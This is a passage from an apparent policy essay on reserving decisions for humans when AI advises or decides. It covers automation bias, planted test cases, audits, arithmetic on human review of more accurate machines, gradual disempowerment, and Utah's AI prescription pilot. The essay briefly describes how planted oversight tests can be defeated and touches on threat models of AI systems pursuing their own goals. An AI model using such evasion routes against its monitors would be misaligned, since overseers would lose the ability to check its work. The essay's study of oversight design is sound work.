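The software's choice of facts can still suggest an outcome, as it can in the summaries that Quebec's judges may use. Whoever enforces the rule therefore has to inspect that choice, which is much harder than checking for a score.

A milder rule shows the machine's answer only after the human has given one. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this along with two other ways of slowing people down, a delay before the advice appeared and a button they had to press to see it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to accept wrong advice than explaining the advice did. But people liked them less, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others, which matters because a public agency cannot assume that all its staff enjoy it.

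Deciding first also leaves a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used the standard experimental version, in which people answer, see the advice and answer again, so researchers can measure how much the advice changed their answers. A similar record would have shown whether the Colombian judge decided before he consulted ChatGPT.

People can easily get around the rule by typing anything in the first box and waiting for the machine's advice. Breaking the case into smaller questions makes that harder. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) found that working through the steps could help people on difficult tasks when the advice was misleading. But people who made a mistake at one step sometimes then rejected good advice, and the extra mental effort may have offset some of the benefit.

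### Reasons and time

Wisconsin requires judges who use a risk score to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. A duty like this might work partly because people expect to defend what they write. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors from relying too heavily on automated aids when they knew they would have to answer for their accuracy.

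A duty to give written reasons has to apply when an official agrees with a recommendation as well as when she disagrees, or it will further discourage disagreement. Medicine has a stronger version, in which, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes, a doctor may have to name an alternative before she accepts a diagnosis. But language models have made written reasons much weaker evidence that an official thought the decision through, because she can ask a chatbot to write them in her own style, including the rejected alternative.

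People cannot give real reasons for a decision on a file they had no time to read. In a letter on 3 June 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and two other American advocacy groups asked the leaders of the congressional armed services committees for a law on autonomous weapons. It would require a human to approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment" (ARI 2026).

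The groups did not say how much time is enough, and no single number would suit both a planned strike on a bunker and an ambush. A number is easier to set for office work. A minimum time per case is simple to enforce, but an official can evade it by leaving the file open while doing something else. A maximum caseload is better because the official gains nothing by rushing, and her employer can get around it only by falsifying the figures or redefining what counts as a case. However, it requires paying for more staff.

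### Two deciders

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

Suppose each checker misses 30 in 100 false matches. If they judge independently, both will miss about nine. If the second checker trusts the first, both will still miss 30. In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, pairs were as likely as people working alone to follow the computer when it was wrong, which suggests that the worse figure is a real danger. Those pairs worked as a crew, however, and Article 14's requirement to check matches "separately" might prevent some of these errors if employers take it seriously.

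The rule has two large gaps. One of the two checkers may be the person operating the system, according to the recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, also exempts police, migration, border and asylum authorities wherever the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law. Those authorities are among the most likely users of the technology, and a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty.

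A second source of evidence can partly substitute for a second person. Representative Don Beyer's bill, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would require a commander or operator to verify each target of an AI-enabled weapon with "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". The requirement would last five years. The bill would also make the Pentagon identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. It exempts missile defence.

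This is better than requiring another signature, since an officer who looks at the drone's own footage may see that the "launcher" is a lorry carrying pipes. But the wording is loose, because a file that combines an AI's conclusion with one line from an analyst is not *exclusively* AI-generated. The bill's central duty is even looser. It calls for "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses, and any one of the three is enough, so a supervisor who merely watches might satisfy it. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) says the bill addresses the right question but warns that the answer cannot come down to "who clicks last".

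Beyer introduced the bill on 16 July with two Democrats and a Republican, Tom Barrett, and the House referred it to the Armed Services Committee. It would require the Pentagon to report, within a year of the bill becoming law, how often the new procedures had delayed or prevented the use of force. The bill doesn't require the Pentagon to report how many mistaken strikes the procedures had prevented, so the report would not let Congress weigh their drawbacks against their benefits.

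### Planted errors and audits

Airport security staff spend hours looking at X-ray images of bags that contain nothing dangerous. To keep them alert, software sometimes adds an image of a gun or knife to the X-ray of a real bag. The screener presses a button if she sees the weapon, a message on the screen identifies it as a test, and her employer learns how many she catches. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in 2005 that people doing a laboratory search task missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

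Reviewers of AI recommendations have the same problem, and it gets worse as the AI improves because errors become rarer. An agency could plant files with recommendations it knows are wrong and record how often reviewers catch them. This would directly measure the ability that Green says people lack. It would also answer Laux and Ruschemeier's concern that a single decision seldom proves automation bias and that re-creating the conditions afterwards would cost too much. Article 14 does not require planted cases, but a technical standard on effective oversight could.

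Staff can defeat the tests if they learn to recognise them, for instance because the invented claimants all live in the same town. The tests also cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

Audits use real cases. According to Liang, the defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June would require autonomous weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes *over-reliance*, accepting wrong advice, from *under-reliance*, rejecting right advice. An auditor should measure both, since an override rate alone proves little.

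Suppose independent experts re-examine 200 of an official's decisions and find that the software was wrong in 20 and right in 180. The official corrected 14 of the errors and wrongly overrode nine of the correct results, so her override rate is 23 in 200, or 11.5%. Her over-reliance is 30%, because she accepted six of the 20 errors, and her under-reliance is nine in 180, or 5%. These figures show that she reads the files but still misses errors.

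If managers reward a particular override rate, officials will reach it by making trivial changes. Even honest auditors cannot fully check officials' decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that a legal decision can only be tested by another legal decision, so experts can tell whether an official misread a payslip but not whether she was right to show mercy.

### Practice without the machine

All these designs depend on a person who could do the job alone. The Polish colonoscopy study suggested that doctors may lose some of that ability within months. Airlines have faced the problem for longer, and in 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand more often.

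The *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require the Pentagon to study which military skills decline when people use AI, starting in August 2027. Senators Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, proposed the bill. Researchers would measure performance before the AI is introduced, while people use it and after it is removed, and record how long people take to recover. The bill does not order anyone to practise unaided, which is reasonable while so little evidence exists. The Office of Senator Kelly (2026) says the 2027 defence bill includes key provisions of the act. The House passed its own version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

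A rule that staff must practise working without the machine is easy to make but also easy to neglect. When a backlog grows, managers will cancel the practice day first. If the machine is more accurate than the staff, practising on live cases also harms the people involved, so closed files are better for practice.

### Reviewing a benefit refusal

Suppose an agency pays a benefit to people whose health prevents them from working more than 15 hours a week. Software may approve clear claims, but only an official may refuse one. The agency wants a court to be able to tell, a year later, whether an official really did. It could combine the designs like this:

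1. Before launch, officials try the process on several hundred closed claims with agreed answers, and the agency publishes how many wrong recommendations they caught.
2. An official opens each file without seeing a recommendation. The software may sort and transcribe the documents, with a link from every line to the original.
3. She answers each legal question in the claim and names the evidence she relied on. The system records the time and locks her answers.
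4. She then sees the machine's assessment, keeps or changes her answers, and explains why in either case.
5. She receives at most 12 files in a six-hour day, or one every half hour.
6. For one refusal in ten, a second official decides afresh without seeing either earlier answer.
7. One file in 50 is a test with a wrong recommendation and no real claimant, which gives her about 50 tests a year.

A roofer with a back injury might lose his claim and argue in court that no human decided it. If the record shows that the official spent 25 minutes on the file and refused the claim because a physiotherapist had described him carrying tiles all day, she decided it, even though the machine then agreed with her. The court can fairly infer that she didn't decide it if she gave her first answer eight seconds after opening the file, used the same words as in 400 other answers, and caught the error in only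 four of her last 50 tests.

The record would be hardest to interpret if she first granted the claim, then refused it after seeing the machine's assessment. If she wrote that the assessment had pointed her to a letter she had overlooked, she used the machine as an adviser. If she wrote only "changed following assessment", the machine probably made the decision.

The law also has to attach a consequence to a missing or empty record. It could presume that the refusal was automated and void it. That would spare the roofer the burden of proof that the court in Munich places on rejected borrowers.

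A determined official could still paste each file into her own chatbot, wait 20 minutes and copy out its reasons. She would even pass the tests, because a good model would catch the planted errors. The agency could block outside software, but a conversation would be harder to fake. Each month a supervisor could pick a few of her recent refusals and ask her to explain them using only the claimants' documents.

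If officials spend half an hour on each case, 1,000 possible refusals a week take 500 hours, which would occupy about 17 officials who each spend 30 hours a week on files. At 72 seconds each, the same cases take 20 hours, so one official could review them all.

Courts could adopt only some of these measures. Chubut's highest court treats a judge's deliberation as secret, which would rule out locking in a judge's first answer if a party could later read it. Nobody should add an invented defendant to a judge's case list, either. Courts could still limit caseloads, and they could log each use of AI, as Brazil already requires.

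## Whether the reasons survive when AI decides better

An agency that pays 17 officials to review refusals that one could sign off needs to believe that the extra work improves the decisions, or that a human decision is worth having anyway. As AI becomes more accurate, it gets harder to believe that people improve the decisions. Critics of reserved decisions can then argue as follows:

1. In some class of cases, a machine decides more accurately than people do.
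2. Keeping a human as the decider makes the outcomes less accurate, even if she can consult the machine.
3. What the state owes people in these cases is an accurate decision.
4. So reserving the decision for humans wrongs everyone who gets a wrong answer because of it.

Suppose officials wrongly refuse five in every 100 applicants who are too ill to work, and software would wrongly refuse only one. Reserving the decision for a person then means that four more people lose their income, and they could reasonably ask what they got in return.

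In *Chief Justice Robots*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) would evaluate an AI judge by the opinions it writes. He imagines contests in which a program and human judges write opinions. In the version that Axios' *Can judging be automated?* describes, a panel of people rates them. Volokh thinks people should in principle accept the program as a judge if it regularly wins and engineers can protect it from hacking, even though its opinions don't come from human judgement. He compares it to a program that diagnoses illness reliably, which patients should want to use whether or not anyone calls it intelligent.

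Aziz Huq reaches a similar position by elimination. He considers whether a general right to a human decision could rest on accuracy, on people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, on the state's duty to treat them as individuals, or on harm to third parties, and concludes that none of these justifies such a right. He prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which courts could enforce against bias, invasions of privacy and unfair procedure.

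Many governments have nonetheless endorsed human review of important automated decisions, at least on paper. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among them. The promises are often vague. For example, an American one quoted in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* offers people a human alternative only "where appropriate".

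### How well machines decide now

Most countries reserve medical diagnosis for licensed doctors. Human and AI diagnoses can be compared fairly cleanly, because doctors can often establish later what was wrong with a patient. On 22 October 2026 the journal *Science* published a Microsoft study of MAI-DxO, a system that works towards a diagnosis step by step, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains. Several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, choose tests and challenge one another. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right in 80% and the physicians in 47%.

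In *의사보다 낫네*, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) relays the technology site TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard. Specialists would presumably narrow the gap, but in an emergency ward at night a generalist may be the only doctor available. The cases were also simulations, and Microsoft has only just begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. If the emergency result held in that study, a rule requiring doctors to diagnose without the system would leave about 33 more patients in every 100 misdiagnosed.

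Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, while the opposite was true of the judges. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described another test, about which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

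Models did much worse on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), their answers were factually correct 72% of the time on average, but their legal reasoning was accurate less than 40% of the time. Newer models have since replaced them, so the scores probably understate what AI can do now. But an answer that, in one examiner's words, "looks legitimate until you read it carefully" could still win over a panel in Volokh's contest that reads quickly.

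The most practical legal comparison comes from debt cases. When a company sues over an unpaid credit card and the defendant does not respond, the company can ask for a *default judgment*, which the court grants without a trial if the company's papers are in order. The Los Angeles court's research attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. In 4% the company should have got no judgment, and in 10% it should have got less money. The researchers had drawn 92 of these cases at random from requests for a default judgment. Six of the 92 had fatal defects, and the court had rejected none of the six.

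The researchers then built an assistant on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and compared it with law students who had up to ten minutes for each case. The assistant was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements. There is already good evidence that a machine can decide more accurately than people on checks like these, where the answer is in the file.

### "Better" without a right answer

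It is less clear that GPT-4o did better than the 31 judges. If the law makes a defendant's likeability irrelevant, GPT-4o decided the appeal more accurately. But *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, from the University of Chicago Law School, repeats a newspaper's suggestion that the judges may have shown either fallibility or superior wisdom. Posner noted that law students apply rules as rigidly as AI does, and asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges.

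Where the law leaves a choice, someone has to define "better" before anyone can measure it. Suppose any sentence from nine to 18 months is lawful for a burglary. A program might be better because it treats similar burglars alike, though a program that gave every burglar 18 months would also meet that standard. A program might instead be better because it chooses the sentence a judge would have chosen with more time to think. It might be better because its sentences lead to fewer new burglaries, which is measurable but assumes that preventing crime matters more than what the offender deserves. Or it might be better because lawyers prefer its reasons to a judge's when they don't know who wrote them.

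Volokh relies on this last standard, and AI already does well by it. In *Law Professors Prefer AI over Peer Answers*, 16 American law professors wrote 40 questions about contract law, answered them, and compared answers without knowing their source. They preferred the AI's answer to another professor's about 75% of the time. These were short answers for students, so the result does not show that a model would write better judgments. The study also measured what persuades law professors, and a persuasive defence of an 18-month sentence does not make that sentence fairer than a nine-month one.

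Some lawyers hope that language models can at least settle what words mean. Posner mentioned a federal appeals judge who had asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, dispute that consulting a model makes judging more objective. Their doubt seems justified, because the judge still chooses which model to ask and how to phrase the question.

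In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object more broadly to the argument that machines must decide better because human judgement is so flawed. They point out that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Evidence that judges are biased doesn't prove that a machine would do better. A direct comparison on the same cases can prove that, but only for the parts of a decision that have a right answer.

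### When a human checks a better machine

A defender of human judges could accept that a machine is more accurate and propose showing judges its answer. If a judge with the machine's answer were more accurate than the machine alone, reserving the decision for the judge would not reduce accuracy.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' *g*, which measures differences in standard deviations. People with AI still did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made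 the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also how most reserved decisions work.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect this is because people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust themselves. In one study they discuss, the AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, an equally accurate AI worked with people who were right 81% of the time on their own, and together they were right 90% of the time.

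In some studies, though, people working with AI scored higher than the AI alone. In the debt study, students working alone were correct about 88% of the time, the assistant alone 93%, and students with the assistant 94%, averaged over the seven requirements. Students with the assistant beat it on six of the seven, although the differences were not statistically significant, and they caught most of its mistakes. The assistant had cited the exact lines in the file that supported each recommendation, so students could check an answer faster than they could find one. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that people who answered just over a third of quiz questions correctly on their own reached 81.7% in teams with AI, while the best AI on each team got about three-quarters right. People seldom supplied an answer that neither of their two AI partners had given, so they helped mainly by choosing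 well between their partners' answers.

Two deciders can correct each other only if they make different mistakes. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) expresses this as the correlation between their errors, which is high when both tend to fail on the same cases. A judge who learned the law from the same published rulings as a model may make many of the same mistakes. She could add more if she knew something the model didn't, such as how a witness behaved in court.

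People might also do better if they found out when they were wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Only ten included experiments that gave participants the correct answers. Where the AI explained its advice and participants got this feedback, the human–AI combination tended to beat the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = 0.30), although the estimate is uncertain. With explanations but no feedback, it clearly did worse (*g* = −0.31). No study had varied the feedback experimentally, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. Even if feedback works, courts can offer little of it, because a judge who decides which of two witnesses to believe rarely learns the truth.

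Human review can become harmful as machines improve. Suppose a reviewer looks at 10,000 decisions, catches 20% of the machine's errors and wrongly changes 1% of its correct outcomes.

| Machine's error rate | Errors before review | Errors she fixes | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 200 | 90 | 890 |
| 5% | 500 | 100 | 95 | 495 |
| 1% | 100 | 20 | 99 | 179 |
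| 0.1% | 10 | 2 | 100 | 108 |

When the machine's error rate is 5%, she makes almost no difference, and at 1% she nearly doubles the number of errors, although she is no less careful. If she catches a share *c* of errors and spoils a share *s* of correct outcomes, review helps only when the machine's error rate is above *s*/(*c* + *s*), which here is about 4.8%. If she caught 60% of errors, the threshold would fall to 1.6%. An agency therefore needs to know both shares. *READY or Not* (2026), a proposal for testing AI agents before companies deploy them, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or state openly as an assumption.

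An agency could also show her only the doubtful cases. If the software makes 100 errors and can pick out 500 cases that contain half of them, she fixes ten errors and adds about five, which is slightly better than no review. But the other 9,500 people then get a machine's decision, so a reservation forbids the use of a human that improves accuracy most.

Counting all errors equally can be misleading, though. Suppose the machine's 10,000 decisions are all criminal convictions, 1% of them are wrong, and the reviewer can overturn convictions but not add any. She frees 20 innocent people and 99 guilty ones. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. By that ratio she is well worth keeping, even though she makes the court less accurate overall.

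### How much accuracy the other reasons are worth

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that if people would get the best results by always following the AI, it is fair to ask why a human should take part at all, unless there is an ethical or legal reason. Kerr and Mathen (2014), in *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, offer a way to look for such a reason by asking what would follow if people discovered that the Chief Justice of the United States was a robot. The text of his past rulings would be unchanged, so anyone who now objected to them would need a reason that doesn't depend on their quality. The test is imperfect because many people would mainly resent the deception.

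Several reasons for having people decide would still hold even if machines never erred, but they do not all justify the same loss of accuracy. Suppose people get 5% of decisions wrong and a machine gets 1% wrong. Reserving 10,000 decisions for people would then produce 400 extra errors.

Where self-government applies, it is worth some loss of accuracy, and that loss is usually small. A vote does not estimate a correct answer, so a machine cannot cast it more accurately. Parliaments can still do great harm by ignoring good forecasts, but they can use a machine's forecasts without giving up the vote. Much the same is true of choosing among lawful sentences, where accuracy matters for the facts but cannot settle the choice.

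The need for someone to answer for a decision justifies very few of the 400 errors. Except in cases of criminal blame, the law can make a person answerable for the machine's decision. Most people harmed by a wrong decision would also presumably have preferred a correct one.

Dignity and role-reversibility, the idea that a judge should be someone who could stand trial herself, conflict with accuracy more directly. If juries wrongly convicted 30 of every 1,000 people they found guilty and a machine only five, keeping juries would mean 25 more innocent people in prison. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would keep the jury anyway. Their position is easier to accept if the difference is one wrongful conviction in 1,000 than if it is 25, because imprisoning an innocent person is also a grave failure to respect that person. A state could preserve some of what they value by letting a machine find the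 facts and giving a human the power to spare people, but not to convict them.

The ability of human soldiers and police to refuse orders is valuable in the way insurance is. Suppose that relying on them causes 400 extra wrongful injuries a year but lowers the yearly chance that a ruler turns the security forces on the population from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. If such an attack would injure a million people, human forces prevent an average of 1,000 injuries a year, which is more than the 400 extra they cause. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but a small reduction in the chance of a very large harm can outweigh many ordinary mistakes. This argument gives little reason to keep humans calculating pensions, since automating that work gives a ruler few new ways to attack anyone.

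The state owes people more than accuracy, but reasons that justify a small loss of accuracy may not justify a large one. A rule that reserves a decision for humans could therefore become indefensible once machines decide much better than people, even though the reasons for the rule haven't changed.

### Whether people think an AI judge is fair

People's sense of fairness also matters, because they may not accept even an accurate ruling if they think the court treated them unfairly. In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that ordinary people rated proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than proceedings before a human judge. The gap narrowed when the AI gave the parties a hearing and when its decision was easier to understand, and in some comparisons it disappeared.

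The gap seemed to come more from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that the parties had no chance to speak. Good evidence that AI judges are accurate could therefore weaken much of the public's objection. But participants in such experiments read about other people's cases, and someone who has just lost her home because of a machine's ruling may feel differently. Stakes matter to the legal journalist Lat, who writes in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)* that he would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot" on his traffic ticket.

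Attitudes measured today may also change once people are used to AI rulings. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), Re and Solow-Niederman warn that AI adjudication could make the legal system harder to understand, more dependent on data, alienating and disillusioning. They also predict that people will come to value consistent rules over case-by-case judgement, which would make surveys hard to interpret. Someone who has received identical rulings from a machine for years may find a human judge's variations unfair and tell a researcher that the machine is fairer. She might be right, since people can learn to notice an injustice they used to tolerate, or she might have stopped expecting a judge to listen to anything unusual about her case. Dividing the work between human and AI judges would not necessarily prevent this, and Re and Solow-Niederman expect such a division to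 create other problems.

Posner would keep a human for very close cases. He told his audience that he wanted a person to "flip the coin so we can argue about it". If a case is evenly balanced, letting a human decide it doesn't reduce accuracy, because neither answer is more likely to be right. But a court would first have to identify those cases, and if it used a machine to do so, the machine would decide which people got a human judge.

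## What makes a reserved domain hold or give way

Courts may hand routine cases to machines before anyone has settled whether they should, because judges are slow and expensive. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) says "basic economics" will inevitably lead to machines informing or directing routine rulings. He expects courts to use such programs at first only where both parties agree. He thinks acceptance will then "rapidly become automatic" as people find out how much time and money they save.

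Suppose a customer owes a plasterer £900, and the local court offers a machine's ruling tomorrow for £20 or a judge's in 14 months for £120. Both sides pick the machine. If nine in ten litigants do the same, the justice ministry will probably employ fewer judges for small claims. Later litigants will still be able to choose a judge, but they may have to wait even longer than 14 months.

A domain reserved for judges can also give way without anyone's consent, even if the rule that judges decide stays the same. Legal Futures' *Vos* reports a lecture to the Supreme Court of New South Wales in which Vos predicted that some judges would be tempted to use language models in ways their guidance forbids. He said that if a judge has 1,000 machine-made decisions to check, pressure of time and money will "inevitably lead to judicial approval".

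Vos does not want people to lose human judges in this way. He thinks they should give up the right to one only "with their eyes open", with fully informed consent and after parliament has debated and changed the law. But consent that has become automatic is hardly informed, so if his forecast is right, these conditions will probably be hard to meet. The forecast could be wrong about timing. He thinks AI advice to judges on the outcome of cases is still "some way ahead" in common law countries, and expects change to be slow before it speeds up.

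### When competitors remove people

Cost puts pressure on a single court. Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a stronger pressure that comes from rivals. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
2. As AI gets better and cheaper, an organisation that keeps people in these roles bears a cost that its rivals can avoid.
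3. Each organisation therefore replaces people, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did.
4. Organisations that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to reverse the change.

This can happen without any AI system rebelling. The changes also reinforce one another. For example, a government that gets its revenue from AI companies' profits instead of wages has less reason to listen when wage earners ask for human officials back.

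In a 2025 reply on the forum LessWrong, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted this would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its user intends, because people could then use their own AI systems to notice the danger and protect their interests. He worried more about AI systems that pursue goals of their own and about people who use AI to seize power. In 2021, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had replied similarly to an earlier version of the argument.

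The reply is strong where people still have something to bargain with. A loyal AI adviser could tell a citizen how her government was sidelining her, but if the government needed neither her taxes nor her work, knowing this might not help her much. The more serious weakness here is that competition differs so much between domains. An army that waits for an officer to approve each strike may lose to one that doesn't, but a German family court loses nothing when a French one automates.

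### Five features that affect stability

Cost and competition suggest some features that should make a reservation more or less likely to last:

- *How many decisions there are.* A country can afford to have people make a few important decisions carefully, but not millions of small ones.
- *How much automation saves*, in money or in time.
- *Whether rivals gain by defecting*, that is, by automating while others hold back.
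- *Whether a breach can be seen.* Nobody can punish a breach they cannot detect.
- *Whether the people affected can opt out* of the human decision and accept a machine's. If they can, the reservation can erode one choice at a time, as Vos expects.

The table scores five reserved domains from 0 to 2 on each feature, where 2 means the feature helps the reservation hold. The scores rest on judgement, and there is no evidence that the five features deserve equal weight.

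| Domain | Number | Savings | Rivals' gain | Visibility | Opting out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting in elections | 2: a few per voter | 2: tiny | 1: possible for a party | 1: a machine's ballot is detectable, its advice is not | 2: not allowed | 8 |
| Sentencing | 1: many | 1: moderate | 2: almost none | 1: a signed draft is hard to detect | 2: rarely allowed | 7 |
| Nuclear launch | 2: almost none | 1: minutes, but little money | 1: doubtful | 0: systems are secret | 2: impossible | 6 |
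| Targeting | 0: hundreds a day in a large war | 0: large | 0: large | 0: systems are secret | 2: impossible | 2 |
| Small claims | 0: very many | 0: large | 1: some, for private arbitrators | 1: as for sentencing | 0: easy if the law permits | 2 |

Targeting and small claims have the same low total but would need different remedies. A parliament that wants human judges for small claims can pay for them and forbid litigants to opt out, whatever other countries do. Reserving targeting decisions for humans would put its country at a military disadvantage unless rivals agreed to a limit and it could check that they complied.

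The total for nuclear launch is probably too low, because the list omits two considerations. A president who automated the decision would give up the greatest power of the office, and one mistake could destroy the country. Both considerations help explain why governments make promises about launch that they refuse to make about targeting. The steps before the launch order would score much lower, because warning systems process data continuously and a government could automate their assessments without its rivals' knowing.

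The scores for sentencing and voting concern the formal act. A judge will very likely still pronounce sentence in 20 years, but whether she chooses the sentence herself will depend more on her caseload and on what the software shows her.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing what happens when a government gradually opens a reserved domain to AI. State and federal law do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived the requirements for a pilot scheme and that the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

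The pilot uses an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits it to renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for medicines that a licensed professional has already prescribed. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Human checks diminish in three phases:

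1. A licensed practitioner must authorise every renewal. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes this as physician review for the first 250 patients.
2. The company checks a sample of 10% of cases.
3. The company checks cases at random.

Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information about the rest. After a second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, 97% of the recommendations had approval from at least one doctor. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and reviewers thought it was too cautious in 31% of these.

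These results are encouraging, but the test was weak. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has begun an independent review. The second doctor saw only cases the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the approval figure but not lower it.

The second phase will depend heavily on the remaining doubts. At the same rates, the AI would approve 720 of every 1,000 requests, and 648 of those renewals would go out unchecked. Doctors would have held back on about 58 of the 648 by the first reviewers' standard, or about 19 if a second doctor's approval is enough. Most of those renewals might be harmless. To judge whether the number is acceptable, the state would need to know how often reviewers would question renewals that doctors approve without AI.

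Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had been too cautious about. That is a sensible use of the results, but it may also push the system only toward more approvals, because patients complain at once when they have to wait for a doctor but may not notice for months that they are still taking a drug they should have stopped.

About three months into the pilot, the state office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the office examined whether the pilot should depend on the AI having access to a patient's existing health record. Without the record,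 the AI relies more on what the patient remembers to mention.

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that it had learned of the pilot only after the system went live. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, the office replied that a doctor still reviewed every recommendation. This was true, but it addressed only the first phase, which the pilot is meant to move beyond. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

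By October 2026 the scheme had grown to include pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had joined (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The newer projects include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and they have outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

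Prescription renewals would score badly on nearly all five features. There are huge numbers of them, automation saves doctors' time, companies compete to provide it, and patients choose to use it. The pilot therefore fits the analysis, though one case cannot confirm it. Utah also never had to repeal the general rule, because its legislature had let an office exempt companies for one to three years. Each successful exemption makes the next easier to justify. Temporary exemptions are a better way to learn than waiting for doctors to start signing whatever the software suggests, provided the state is willing to end a pilot that goes badly.

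### Guidance, statutes, constitutions and treaties

Supporters of a reservation can try to make it harder to undo. Guidance is the easiest form to write and to change. Quebec's chief judges can revise their guidelines on AI without asking parliament, which helps while the technology is changing quickly. But a government can abandon guidance just as easily. The Pentagon, for example, can rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons without a vote in Congress.

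When a statute reserves a decision for a human, the government must win a public vote in the legislature before it can automate that decision. This protection is weaker than it looks, because legislators can let an agency waive the requirement, as in Utah, or replace an official's discretion with rules that a computer can apply, as in Australia.

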